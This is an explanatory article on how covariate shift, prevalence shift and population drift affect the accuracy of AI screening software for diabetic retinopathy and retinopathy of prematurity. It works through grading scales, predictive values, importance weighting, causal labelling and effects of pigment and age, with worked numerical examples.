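# Covariate shift and population drift in deployed ophthalmology AI

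## Eye images, disease labels and how screening software is tested

Covariate shift and population drift are two ways the patients and images a medical AI system handles in use can come to differ from those its developers trained and tested it on. In ophthalmology, the problem arises mostly in screening, the routine examination of people without symptoms. A nurse or technician photographs the inside of the eye, and software determines whether the patient should see a specialist. The software's accuracy depends on the program, the patients, the cameras and the clinic, all of which change.

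Health services want such software because there are too few people to examine the images. There are 589 million adults with diabetes and about 233,000 ophthalmologists, according to a 2026 review of diabetic eye screening in Retinal Physician. Roughly 30% of people with diabetes have some damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. By 2017–18 the English programme alone was screening 2.2 million people a year, and up to three trained people graded each set of photographs.

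### Fundus photographs and OCT scans

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. It shows the retina and its blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula, the central patch that gives sharp vision. One photograph covers only part of the retina, so how much is captured depends on the screening protocol. England, Wales and Northern Ireland take two 45-degree photographs of each eye after drops that widen the pupil, according to the UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026). Scotland takes one photograph of each eye and uses drops only when a small pupil spoils the picture.

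Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures depth by sending light into the eye and building cross-sections of the retina from the reflections. Clinical Services Journal's *Digital eye screening for people with diabetes could save hundreds of thousands of hospital appointments* describes a scan that combines more than 1,000 images into a three-dimensional picture and reveals changes, such as retinal thickening, that colour photographs do not show. The English programme uses OCT for people at higher risk, a group of around 60,000, compared with 3.3 million in routine photographic screening.

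### Diabetic retinopathy and its grades

High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina. At first, tiny bulges called microaneurysms form and sometimes leak. In the pre-proliferative stage, bleeding and vessel changes become widespread. In the proliferative stage, the retina is short of oxygen and grows fragile new vessels, which can bleed, scar and pull the retina off the wall of the eye. At any stage, fluid can collect in the macula and cause swelling, called macular oedema, which blurs central vision.

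British graders record these stages as R0 (none) to R3 (proliferative), with M0 or M1 for the absence or presence of disease at the macula and U for an ungradable image. Referable disease means R2, R3 or M1. A patient with R1 and a healthy macula is screened again in a year or two. American products use a different scale. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested how well a product called AEYE-DS detects "more-than-mild" retinopathy, defined as level 35 or above on the ETDRS research scale, or clinically significant macular oedema. An eye can be positive under one rule and negative under the other, so two products' accuracy figures may describe different tasks.

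These labels are all human judgements, and how people make them affects the test. In England, a first grader looks at every image set. A second grader reviews those marked R1, R2 or M1 and a random 10% of the normal ones, and an arbitrator settles disagreements. About nine in ten of the sets that the first grader calls normal are therefore graded by only one person. If researchers use the programme's final grade as the reference standard, they are partly comparing first graders with themselves, and the UK National Screening Committee review judged the largest British evaluation to be biased in the human graders' favour. In the AEYE-DS trials, three readers who did not know the software's output graded wide-field photographs and OCT scans, and the majority decided, which is a stricter standard but one that few clinics could afford for routine patients.

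### Retinopathy of prematurity

In a baby born early, the blood vessels of the retina have not yet grown out to its edge. Their growth can stall and then resume abnormally, and in the worst cases the retina detaches. Altit, Beltempo and colleagues (2026) report in the Canadian Paediatric Society's guidance, *Retinopathy of prematurity*, that half of Canadian infants born before 31 weeks develop the disease and that 15% of those need treatment.

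Doctors describe retinopathy of prematurity by zone (how far from the optic disc the vessels stop) and by stage (how the border between retina with and without vessels looks). Stage 1 is a thin line, stage 2 a raised ridge, and stage 3 new vessels growing out of the retina. Stages 4 and 5 are partial and total detachment. Plus disease, a separate sign that strongly affects treatment decisions, means the retinal vessels have become abnormally wide and twisted. Stage 2 disease in the middle zone needs treatment within 48 to 72 hours if plus disease is present, and another exam in one to two weeks if it is absent.

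A single normal examination does little to rule out later disease, because the timing of onset follows postmenstrual age, meaning weeks of pregnancy plus weeks since birth. The Canadian schedule sets the first examination at 31 weeks for infants born at 22 to 27 weeks, which is nine weeks after birth for those born at 22 weeks and four for those born at 27. Examinations are then repeated at intervals of up to three weeks, often one week or less, until the vessels have matured or the disease has regressed. One infant therefore supplies several sets of images, each at a different age, and a developer's dataset reflects the schedule of the hospital that took them.

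The label is also less clear-cut than the treatment rule suggests. The *International Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity, Third Edition* (2021), describes vessel changes as a continuous spectrum from normal to plus disease, so the cutoff between them is a convention. Experts shown the same eyes disagree widely about which have plus disease, according to a 2025 Retinal Physician article on AI for retinopathy of prematurity. The research group behind the i-ROP system responded with software that scores vascular severity on a scale instead of giving a yes or no.

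### From an image to a score to a referral

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. Older programs measured features that engineers had specified, such as microaneurysms. Most recent programs are neural networks. A network passes the pixel values through many layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. For a yes-or-no question, the last layer typically produces one number z, which the formula s = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts to a score s between 0 and 1.

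During training, developers supply images with known labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that scores rise for diseased eyes and fall for healthy ones. Nobody specifies what a haemorrhage looks like. Training reinforces any pattern in the pixels that correlated with the label in the training images, which can include the tint of one manufacturer's camera if sicker patients happened to be photographed with it. The score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the patients who score 0.3 have the disease.

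Someone then has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the software flags the patient. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. In the British evidence review, the product RetinaLyze did at least as well as human graders at both finding retinopathy and clearing healthy eyes at one threshold, but the same network was worse than the graders at clearing healthy eyes when the threshold was lower.

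Many systems check image quality before they grade. In the AEYE-DS trials, the operator had up to three attempts at a usable photograph and, if all failed, three more after pupil-widening drops. Over 99% of participants got a result.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have referable disease, using software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Those accuracy figures are realistic. *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (Joseph, Wang and He, 2026) cites a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 90% across 34 real-world studies of diabetic screening.

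| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In this example, software screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 90 of 180, or 50%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, 810 of 820, or 98.8%.

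A test that is "90% accurate" has a PPV of only 50% when healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, because the false positives from a tenth of the healthy group equal the true positives from nine-tenths of the sick group. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the table, while the predictive values combine both columns and so depend on how common the disease is. In the first AEYE-DS trial, with sensitivity of 93%, specificity of 91% and prevalence of 12.3%, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report a PPV of 60%, meaning that four in ten referrals were false alarms.

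### Internal testing, external validation and use in clinics

In internal testing, developers set aside some patients from the collection that supplied the training images, then score the network on them after training. These patients' images come from the same cameras and clinics as the training images and are labelled by the same graders, and the UK National Screening Committee review warns that the result can substantially overestimate performance.

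External validation uses independent images, preferably from other sites. The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The review *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers in Chronic Cardiovascular, Neurological, Metabolic, and Renal Diseases* describes a network that predicts which healthy eyes will develop retinopathy within two years. Its AUC was 0.79 in internal validation and 0.70 in external. But the external images showed one field of the retina and the internal ones showed three, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to a change of patients.

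Most external validation is retrospective. Researchers run the software on stored images, which allows fair comparisons between products. When one team ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits in North East London, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, according to Retinal Physician. The share of people with no visible retinopathy who were flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. Every system analyzed the same photographs, so these differences come from the products and their thresholds.

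Testing software on stored images leaves out much of what happens in a clinic. In a prospective study in Thailand, the software performed as well as retina specialists, but it rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality, and bad lighting and weak internet connections interfered with screening. Other trials measure what patients do after screening. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a trial of 2,378 people in 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Of those with referable disease, 35.9% reached a specialist within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. This is a benefit, but attendance figures do not measure how often the software was right. The British reviewers found no study that replaced the first grader with software, kept the later human graders, and compared the final grades with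 those of an all-human service.

### Which systems are in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three products for diabetic retinopathy, all of them autonomous: LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR, cleared in 2018), EyeArt (2020) and AEYE-DS. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, no physician reviews the image during the visit, but the software decides only whether to refer the patient, and a specialist makes the diagnosis.

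National programmes mostly use software to sort images for people. Scotland has done so since 2011 with iGradingM, which sends human graders any image set it classes as ungradable or as showing retinopathy. Portugal also uses software for first grading, and Singapore runs a system called SELENA+ in a semi-automated service. England, Wales and Northern Ireland still rely on human graders. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee repeated in *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye screening programme* (2026) that it does not currently recommend automated grading. It also opened a consultation, which ran to 3 August, on a review that favours trying the better systems inside the NHS. A false alarm from a sorting system takes up some of a grader's time, but a missed case stays undetected unless it falls into the small sample of negatives that people recheck.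 Without that recheck, a miss has the same result as it would with a system that acts alone.

US uptake of AI screening is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for a competitor of the two older products, estimate that those products account for less than 0.1% of all US screenings. The denominators differ, so both figures could be correct.

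Software for the other images is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 the i-ROP group was still developing its system, both as an aid to doctors and as a stand-alone test. The system had detected every case of more-than-mild disease in two telemedicine programmes, in the United States and India. That result is impressive only if specificity is also good, since a program that flagged every infant would also miss no cases. For OCT, Joseph and colleagues describe a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital that matched experts at judging how urgently a patient needs care.

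### A new camera and older patients

For example, the clinic in the table replaces its desktop camera with a handheld one in the same year that a retirement community opens nearby. The handheld camera's photographs differ a little in colour and sharpness. The new patients are older, and more of them have cataracts, which make photographs hazier with either camera. The software and its threshold don't change, but it flags 260 of the next 1,000 patients instead of 180.

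Perhaps the older patients have more retinopathy. If 200 of the 1,000 now have referable disease, and sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, the software flags 180 of them and 80 of the other 800, for a total of 260. Or perhaps disease is no more common than before and the camera has raised the scores of healthy eyes. Then 90 flags are correct, 170 are false, and specificity has dropped to 81%. The number of flags is the same either way, but PPV is 69% if the patients are sicker and 35% if the camera is the cause. Within a few months, specialists' findings on the flagged patients would be enough to tell which explanation is right. But those findings would not cover the 740 people the software passed as healthy, who include any new misses.

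## What covariate shift, prevalence shift and population drift mean

Sicker patients and a new camera both fit the clinic's 260 flags, and they are not the only explanations that do. Probability notation helps to tell them apart. Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label, 1 for referable disease and 0 for none. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the frequency of every pairing of image and label, and it splits into two factors in two ways:

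p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

The bar means "given". In the first split, p(x) is how common each image is, and p(y|x) is the chance that an eye with this image has the disease. In the second, p(y) is the prevalence of the disease, and p(x|y) is how common each image is among eyes with a given diagnosis.

In a simplified example, a clinic's photographs either show red spots or don't, and its software flags every one that does. Before the population changed, 18% of patients had spotted photographs and half of those patients had the disease, so 0.18 × 0.5 = 9% of all patients had both. The same figure can be calculated by starting with the disease. 10% of patients had it and 90% of them had spotted photographs, so 0.10 × 0.9 = 9%. Either calculation works within one population, but the choice matters when the population changes, because a change often affects one factor in a calculation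 and not the other.

### Which factor moves and which stays fixed

Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. The clinic sees more spotted photographs, but the probability of disease given a spotted photograph is still one half.

Prevalence shift means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, more patients have the disease, but diseased and healthy eyes each look as they did before. Machine-learning papers also call this label shift, target shift or prior probability shift.

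Concept shift means that the correct label for the same image has changed, so p(y|x) changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, add that in the pure case p(x) does not change, so the shift cannot be detected from the images alone.

Here are three ways for the clinic to reach 260 flags per 1,000 patients:

| | Before | Prevalence shift | Covariate shift | Camera adds spots to healthy eyes |
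|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted photographs (all flagged) | 180 | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Diseased patients among the flagged | 90 (50%) | 180 (69%) | 130 (50%) | 90 (35%) |
| Diseased patients among the unflagged | 10 (1.2%) | 20 (2.7%) | 9 (1.2%) | 10 (1.4%) |
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% | 13.9% | 10% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 85% | 81% |

Under prevalence shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove this in one line in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The software's output depends on the diagnosis only through the image, so if p(x|y) is unchanged, the software flags the same share of diseased eyes. Only the predictive values change. Under covariate shift, by contrast, a flagged eye is as likely to be diseased as before, but specificity drops. Prevalence also rises, from 10% to 13.9%, even though nobody stipulated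 a change in p(y), and this side effect causes most of the confusion over terms.

Counting flags cannot separate the three cases, and neither can unlabelled inputs alone. Tasche (2023) points out that many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same unlabelled inputs perfectly, so estimating prevalence from them requires an assumption about what stayed fixed. Usually that means assuming either covariate shift or prevalence shift, often based on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

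Published definitions of these terms conflict. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift and found one in which p(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays fixed. In their conclusion, they also misstate prevalence shift as leaving p(y|x) fixed, despite defining it correctly earlier. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) contains the same error. If p(y|x) stayed fixed, prevalence could change only if p(x) changed, which is covariate shift.

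### Where acquisition shift, subgroup shift and population drift belong

These three terms describe something that happened to the cameras or the patients. None of them settles which factor moves.

Acquisition shift is a change in how images are made. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a third variable, z, for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and an image measures imperfectly. A new camera changes p(x|z), the image that a given eye produces, whereas a new group of patients changes p(z), the mix of anatomy among the patients. Roschewitz and colleagues class both as covariate shift because both alter how images look. That label is correct only if the same image still means the same chance of disease. In the last column of the table, both p(x) and p(y|x) change because the new camera leaves specks on pictures of healthy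 retinas. A spotted photograph used to mean disease half the time and now means it about a third of the time.

Subgroup shift has a similar catch. Let g be the group a patient belongs to, such as an age band. For the clinic as a whole,

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,g) p(g|x), summed over the groups.

If a given photograph is equally likely to come from a diseased eye in every group, the group drops out of the sum, and a new mix of groups is pure covariate shift. But if that likelihood is higher for old patients, adding more of them raises p(y|x) for the clinic. For studies whose sites differ in age, Castro and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient's age along with the image. Age is then part of x, so a different mix of ages no longer changes p(y|x).

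Population drift began as another name for covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace the term to 1990s work on populations that change over time. In its narrower sense, it means a change over time in the patients whom a deployed system examines, without specifying which part of the data distribution changes. If a programme starts to screen low-risk people every two years instead of every year, each month's images will include fewer healthy eyes even though nobody's eyes have changed. In *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle*, Nakayama, Matos and colleagues (2024) attribute population drift to changes such as this in practice patterns and health policies.

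Drift over time and a move to a new setting look identical in the notation, since each compares one distribution with another. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, also puts temporal and geographic change under the same heading. In practice the two call for different precautions. A hospital that buys screening software knows when the setting will change and can test the software on its own patients beforehand. Gradual drift has no such date, and a local test covers only patients from the year the hospital ran it.

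Several things usually change at once when a model moves between hospitals. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, a study of X-ray images from three sources, found all five of Castro and colleagues' types of shift relevant to its setting. Patients were younger at one outside site and older at the other. Cancers made up 27 of 103 cases at one of these sites and 447 of 449 at the other.

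### How covariate shift alone lowers accuracy

Covariate shift can lower accuracy even though the correct grade for any given image stays the same and the software processes that image as before. The overall error rate is an average over the images that arrive, so it can change when the mix of images changes.

Suppose the software errs on 5% of clear photographs and 20% of hazy ones. When 10% of photographs are hazy, its error rate is

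0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

If older patients with cataracts then raise the hazy share to 50%, the error rate becomes

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%.

The rate has nearly doubled with no change in the software, the disease or the grading rule. By the same arithmetic, it would fall to 5% if the clinic stopped receiving hazy photographs, so covariate shift can also make a system look better than it is. A developer who discards blurred images before testing lowers the reported rate in the same way.

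The calculation assumes that the error rates for each kind of photograph stay at 5% and 20%. That is reasonable if the additional hazy photographs resemble the old ones. If the new patients have denser cataracts, the hazy group contains photographs of two different types, and the calculation needs to treat them separately.

### Importance weighting

The 12.5% could have been predicted from the original test set. Write p for the source distribution and q for the target, and let ℓ(x,y) be 1 when the software is wrong about an image and 0 when it is right. The target error rate is the average of ℓ over the target:

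E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(x,y)

Covariate shift means that q(y|x) = p(y|x), so the source version can replace the target version. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then gives

E_q[ℓ] = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x,y) = E_p[w(x) ℓ(x,y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

(For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.) The target error rate is therefore the source error rate with each image weighted by w(x). This importance-weighting identity requires no labels from the target.

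Suppose the source test set has 1,000 photographs, and the software gets 45 of the 900 clear ones and 20 of the 100 hazy ones wrong. Clear photographs make up 90% of the source set but 50% of the target data, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Hazy ones go from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5. The weighted errors are 45 × 0.56 ≈ 25 and 20 × 5 = 100, a total of 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%.

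Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, prove that weighted testing stays almost unbiased for any measure of error, model and training method. They also show in a simulation that unweighted testing can mislead badly. They fitted straight lines to a curve, with the training points in one region and the test points mostly in another, and used each kind of testing to choose among 11 ways of fitting the line. Over 1,000 repetitions, the lines chosen by weighted testing had an average error of 0.077 on the test points, close to the best achievable 0.069. The lines chosen by unweighted testing had an average error of 0.356, because they were chosen for fitting well in the training region, where few of the test points lay.

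The proof requires the ratio q(x)/p(x) to be finite, so every kind of image in the target must also occur in the source. If the developer had thrown out all hazy photographs, p(hazy) would be 0 and the weight would be 0.5 divided by 0. Reweighting the clear photographs cannot show how the software handles hazy ones. Castro and colleagues state that training has the same limit, since nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation that the training images lack.

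A source with only a few such images satisfies the condition but gives an imprecise estimate. With 20 errors in 100 hazy photographs, the true error rate on hazy images could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. This makes the target estimate uncertain too, with a range half as wide, from about 8.5% to 16.5%. Large weights make training unstable for the same reason. Sugiyama and colleagues describe a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which improves stability but introduces some bias.

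The weights also have to be estimated. With two kinds of photograph, counting is enough, but a real image has millions of pixels, and no one can tabulate how common each possible image is. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe one method for sources drawn selectively from the target population. It trains a second classifier to predict from the input the probability that a case entered the source, then weights the case in proportion to one over that probability. The method depends on accurate probabilities, but many algorithms produce probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

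### When covariate shift does no harm

The hazy photographs raised the error rate because the software misread a larger share of them than of the clear ones. If it had misread 5% of each kind, the overall error rate would have been 5% whatever the mix. Covariate shift raises the error rate only when the images that become more common are, on average, harder for the software than those that become rarer.

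Covariate shift can also be harmless in the sense that it lowers a model's accuracy without making a different model better. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3*. Suppose a model is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For any single image, no set of probabilities has a better expected score than the true p(y|x). A model that has learned the true p(y|x) is therefore the best possible for every image, and it remains the best however often each image occurs. Its predicted probabilities also stay calibrated. But some hazy photographs may not contain enough information for anyone to grade them correctly. In that case, 12.5% could be the lowest achievable error rate, and retraining would be wasted effort, though taking a better photograph would help.

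Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, warn against relying on this result, even with models as flexible as neural networks. With limited data, training may favour a simple rule that fits well where source images are plentiful and poorly where they are scarce, and the scarce kinds of image may later become common. The true relationship between images and labels, p(y|x), stays the same, but 100 examples may not have been enough for a model to learn it for hazy photographs.

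### Is a change in prevalence a covariate shift?

In their review, Nakayama and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change in the input distribution between training and deployment. They attribute such shifts in ophthalmology to patient demographics, disease prevalence, examination timing and equipment. Lipton and colleagues, by contrast, treat covariate shift and prevalence shift as alternative assumptions, and Roschewitz and colleagues built software to distinguish the two shifts.

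Part of the disagreement comes from a loose definition. The review's definition doesn't require p(y|x) to stay fixed, so it covers almost any change in prevalence, because such a change usually alters the mix of images. The review's heading also names dataset shift alongside covariate shift, so Nakayama and colleagues may have meant the list to cover distribution shift in general. Rotalinti and colleagues define "covariate drift" just as loosely, as any change in p(x). Under this definition, they classify a rise in detected cancers after the pandemic as covariate drift, although they have a separate category, target drift, for changes in prevalence.

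Even with a tighter definition, the answer depends on where the label comes from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have come out differently if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. In their example, a dermatologist who calls a mole suspicious from a picture might have called an edited picture benign, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would be the same however anyone edited the picture. In that case, the disease causes both the biopsy result and the mole's appearance, and the biopsy result serves as a proxy for the disease.

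Schölkopf and colleagues explain why the causal direction matters by assuming that the process that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. If the image causes the label, p(y|x) describes that process, so there is no reason to expect it to change when the mix of images does. If the disease causes the image, p(x|y) is stable and p(y|x) changes with prevalence. *From Statistical to Causal Learning (2022)* states that one should expect p(y|x) to be invariant only when x is the cause.

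Most diabetic screening labels are assigned from the image, so a British grader would give a photograph a higher grade if someone painted haemorrhages onto it. Suppose that diabetes in the district becomes less well controlled, and the share of photographs with widespread bleeding doubles. Referable disease becomes more common, but a grader would still give any particular photograph the same grade. Because p(x) has changed and p(y|x) has not, the rise in prevalence is a covariate shift. The review's list is correct for labels like these, including plus disease in premature infants when an expert judges it from a photograph of the vessels.

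Macular oedema diagnosed by OCT is different. The software sees a colour photograph, while the label comes from the scan, which no editing of the photograph could alter. Suppose yellow deposits show up in the photographs of 60% of eyes with oedema and 5% of eyes without it. At a prevalence of 5%, an eye with deposits has a 39% chance of oedema:

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.39

At a prevalence of 15%, the same formula gives 68%. An identical photograph now indicates a different probability of disease, so this is prevalence shift and not covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence during an epidemic.

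Prevalence shift and covariate shift call for different corrections. A score of 0.39 for the deposits is calibrated at the old prevalence but far too low at the new one, and a simple prevalence correction would fix it. Using that correction for a covariate shift would make accurate scores wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake can drastically degrade calibration.

A shift can meet both definitions at once. Suppose a grading rule assigns every photograph to exactly one grade, and the photographs within each grade look as they always did. A new mix of grades then changes neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y), so it is both covariate shift and prevalence shift, and there is no point arguing over the name. The two differ only when the classes overlap, meaning that the same photograph sometimes comes from a diseased eye and sometimes from a healthy one.

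The editing test doesn't classify every label clearly. Castro and colleagues note that people who annotate images often know the patient's records, so a label may reflect a blood test as well as the image. An experienced reader's grades may also agree so closely with a laboratory result that they can stand in for it. Graders may not apply a fixed rule, either. Lipton and colleagues cite cognitive science research that found people classify an item differently depending on the other items they see with it. A grader who spends the morning on severe cases might then pass a borderline photograph that would have looked alarming among healthy ones, in which case p(y|x) would change with prevalence. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer, and ask researchers to state their causal assumptions.

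### Four changes at one clinic

When a retirement community opens near the clinic, it adds patients of a kind the source already contained, so this is subgroup shift. If the labels are grades read from the photographs, it is also covariate shift, and the clinic can estimate the new error rate with the calculation for hazy photographs, reweighting its old test set by haziness. If the newcomers also have more retinopathy, this is still covariate shift, but the weights must also reflect how many photographs show disease. If the labels come from OCT, the extra disease makes the same photograph more likely to come from a diseased eye, so this is no longer covariate shift and reweighting by image gives the wrong answer.

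The new handheld camera causes an acquisition shift, which can take three forms. Its pictures may look like the hazier ones from the old camera, which is covariate shift and allows reweighting. They may have a colour cast that no source image had, in which case the old data contain no information about how the software will behave, and someone has to collect and label new pictures. Or the camera may produce marks that resemble disease, which lowers p(y|x) for photographs with those marks. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a case from breast screening in which a software update to the X-ray machine tripled the share of women recalled for further tests, although the AI system and its threshold had not changed. If a clinic gets its new camera and its older patients in the same year, a model later trained on the mixed data could learn to treat picture quality as a sign of disease, as Castro and colleagues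 describe.

A new grading rule causes concept shift. Suppose the programme decides that 50 of every 1,000 patients, previously graded as having mild disease, should now see a specialist. The photographs and the software's scores stay the same. If the software flags these 50 no more often than other patients without referable disease, it catches 5 of them. Sensitivity drops from 90 of 100 to 95 of 150, or 63%. Importance weighting doesn't help, because every weight equals 1. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found statistical tests effective at detecting shifts in retinal photographs, but here the photographs have not shifted. Castro and colleagues suggest relabelling at least some of the images, which is slow and expensive. Rotalinti and colleagues count a change to the software's own threshold as concept drift, but it alters neither the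 images nor their correct labels, so it isn't a distribution shift.

The fourth change is that the clinic stops screening everyone and begins to see only patients whom someone else has referred. Let s = 1 mean that a patient is referred. Among those who arrive,

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × p(s=1|x,y) / p(s=1|x).

If the referrer looks only at a photograph like the one the software will analyze, s depends only on x, so the fraction equals 1 and the result is covariate shift. If the referrer acts on the diagnosis, for example after an OCT scan, s depends only on y and the result is prevalence shift.

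The same software can perform very differently at these two clinics, even if their patients have similar rates of disease. Of the original 1,000 patients, 100 have referable disease. If one referrer sends all 180 people with spotted photographs and a random 20 of the rest, about 45% of the 200 arrivals have the disease. A flag still means a 50% chance of disease, but specificity falls from 90% to 18% because most healthy people with clean photographs are not referred. If the other referrer sends all 100 diseased patients and a random 100 of the healthy ones, half of the 200 arrivals have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%, and a flag now means a 90% chance of disease.

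Many referrals depend on both the image (x) and the disease (y). For example, an optician may refer a patient who has visible spots and also complains of blurred vision, which oedema can cause whether or not it shows in the photograph. Neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) is then guaranteed to stay the same. Castro and colleagues use the term "selection bias" only for this case. Correcting for it generally requires knowing how the referrers chose their patients, and the images alone don't contain that information.

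## Differences in age, ethnicity and other patient characteristics

Screening software usually receives a photograph and no other information about the patient, so age or ethnicity can change its output only by changing the photograph. They can also affect measured accuracy through the reference standard, because human graders find some eyes harder to grade than others and may know the patient's age and ethnicity when they assign the grade.

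### How patients' eyes differ in photographs

Melanin, the pigment in skin and hair, also darkens the back of the eye, which can lower both the sensitivity and the specificity of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy. Most of the colour that a camera records there probably comes from the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, according to *Pigmentation and Retinal Pigment Epithelium Thickness*. Haemorrhages are dark red, so they stand out less on a dark background. In *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, an AI system missed 8 of 161 images with more-than-mild retinopathy, and four of the eight contained haemorrhages that blended into the surrounding retina. The system also flagged 18 images of eyes with no retinopathy, probably because of artefacts, clumps of pigment and "tessellated" backgrounds, in which the choroid's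 vessels show through as a mosaic.

Young retinas reflect more light than older ones. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tan-Torres, Praveen and colleagues, 2025) describes this sheen as continuous shiny areas, mostly around the centre of the macula and along the blood vessels. When the sheen breaks up into separate spots near the macula, it can look just like hard exudates, the bright deposits that leaking vessels leave behind and a sign of diabetic damage.

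In older people, a cloudy lens and a small pupil both reduce the light that reaches the camera. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 diabetic inpatients in Germany, without using pupil-widening drops or retaking rejected images. Staff could not get images of 10.5% of patients, and IDx-DR rejected the images of another 26.1%. Patients who received a result had a mean age of 46, compared with 61 for those whose images the software rejected and 64 for those without images. Among patients with a pupil narrower than 3 mm, only 32% received a result. Many of these failures are probably avoidable, since over 99% of participants got a result in the AEYE-DS trials, which allowed retakes and drops.

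*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* shows the same age pattern in a much larger American programme, with 53,998 American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The share with ungradable images rose from 6.8% below age 50 to 31.8% at 70 and over. A study that reports accuracy only for gradable images leaves out these patients, who are not a random sample. In the German hospital, staff failed to get a full set of images from 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, more than three times the overall rate.

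Other eye diseases can produce signs that resemble those of retinopathy. Drusen, the yellowish deposits of age-related macular degeneration, look like exudates, for example. The research model in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, by Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, had a sensitivity of 0.58 for referable retinopathy in eyes with no other recorded disease and 0.82 in eyes that had one. Specificity fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96. The model may not have been better at recognizing retinopathy in eyes with another disease, because a model that mistakes drusen for exudates still gives the correct answer when the eye has both diseases. Judging by the published accuracy figures, retinopathy was also several times more common in this group, so its cases may have been more advanced and easier to see.

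### Measuring pigment instead of ethnicity

Developers often cannot describe the patients in their training data. Fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets record characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025) in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*. They propose a retinal pigment score that anyone can compute from the photographs.

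Their program first discards images of poor quality. It then masks out the blood vessels and the optic disc and averages the colour of the remaining retinal background. It uses a colour system that separates hue from brightness, and drops the brightness so that a dim flash does not make the retina seem more pigmented. This leaves two numbers for each image. A standard statistical method (principal component analysis) finds the direction in which the two vary most across the whole collection. An image's position along that direction is its retinal pigment score, with higher scores meaning more pigment.

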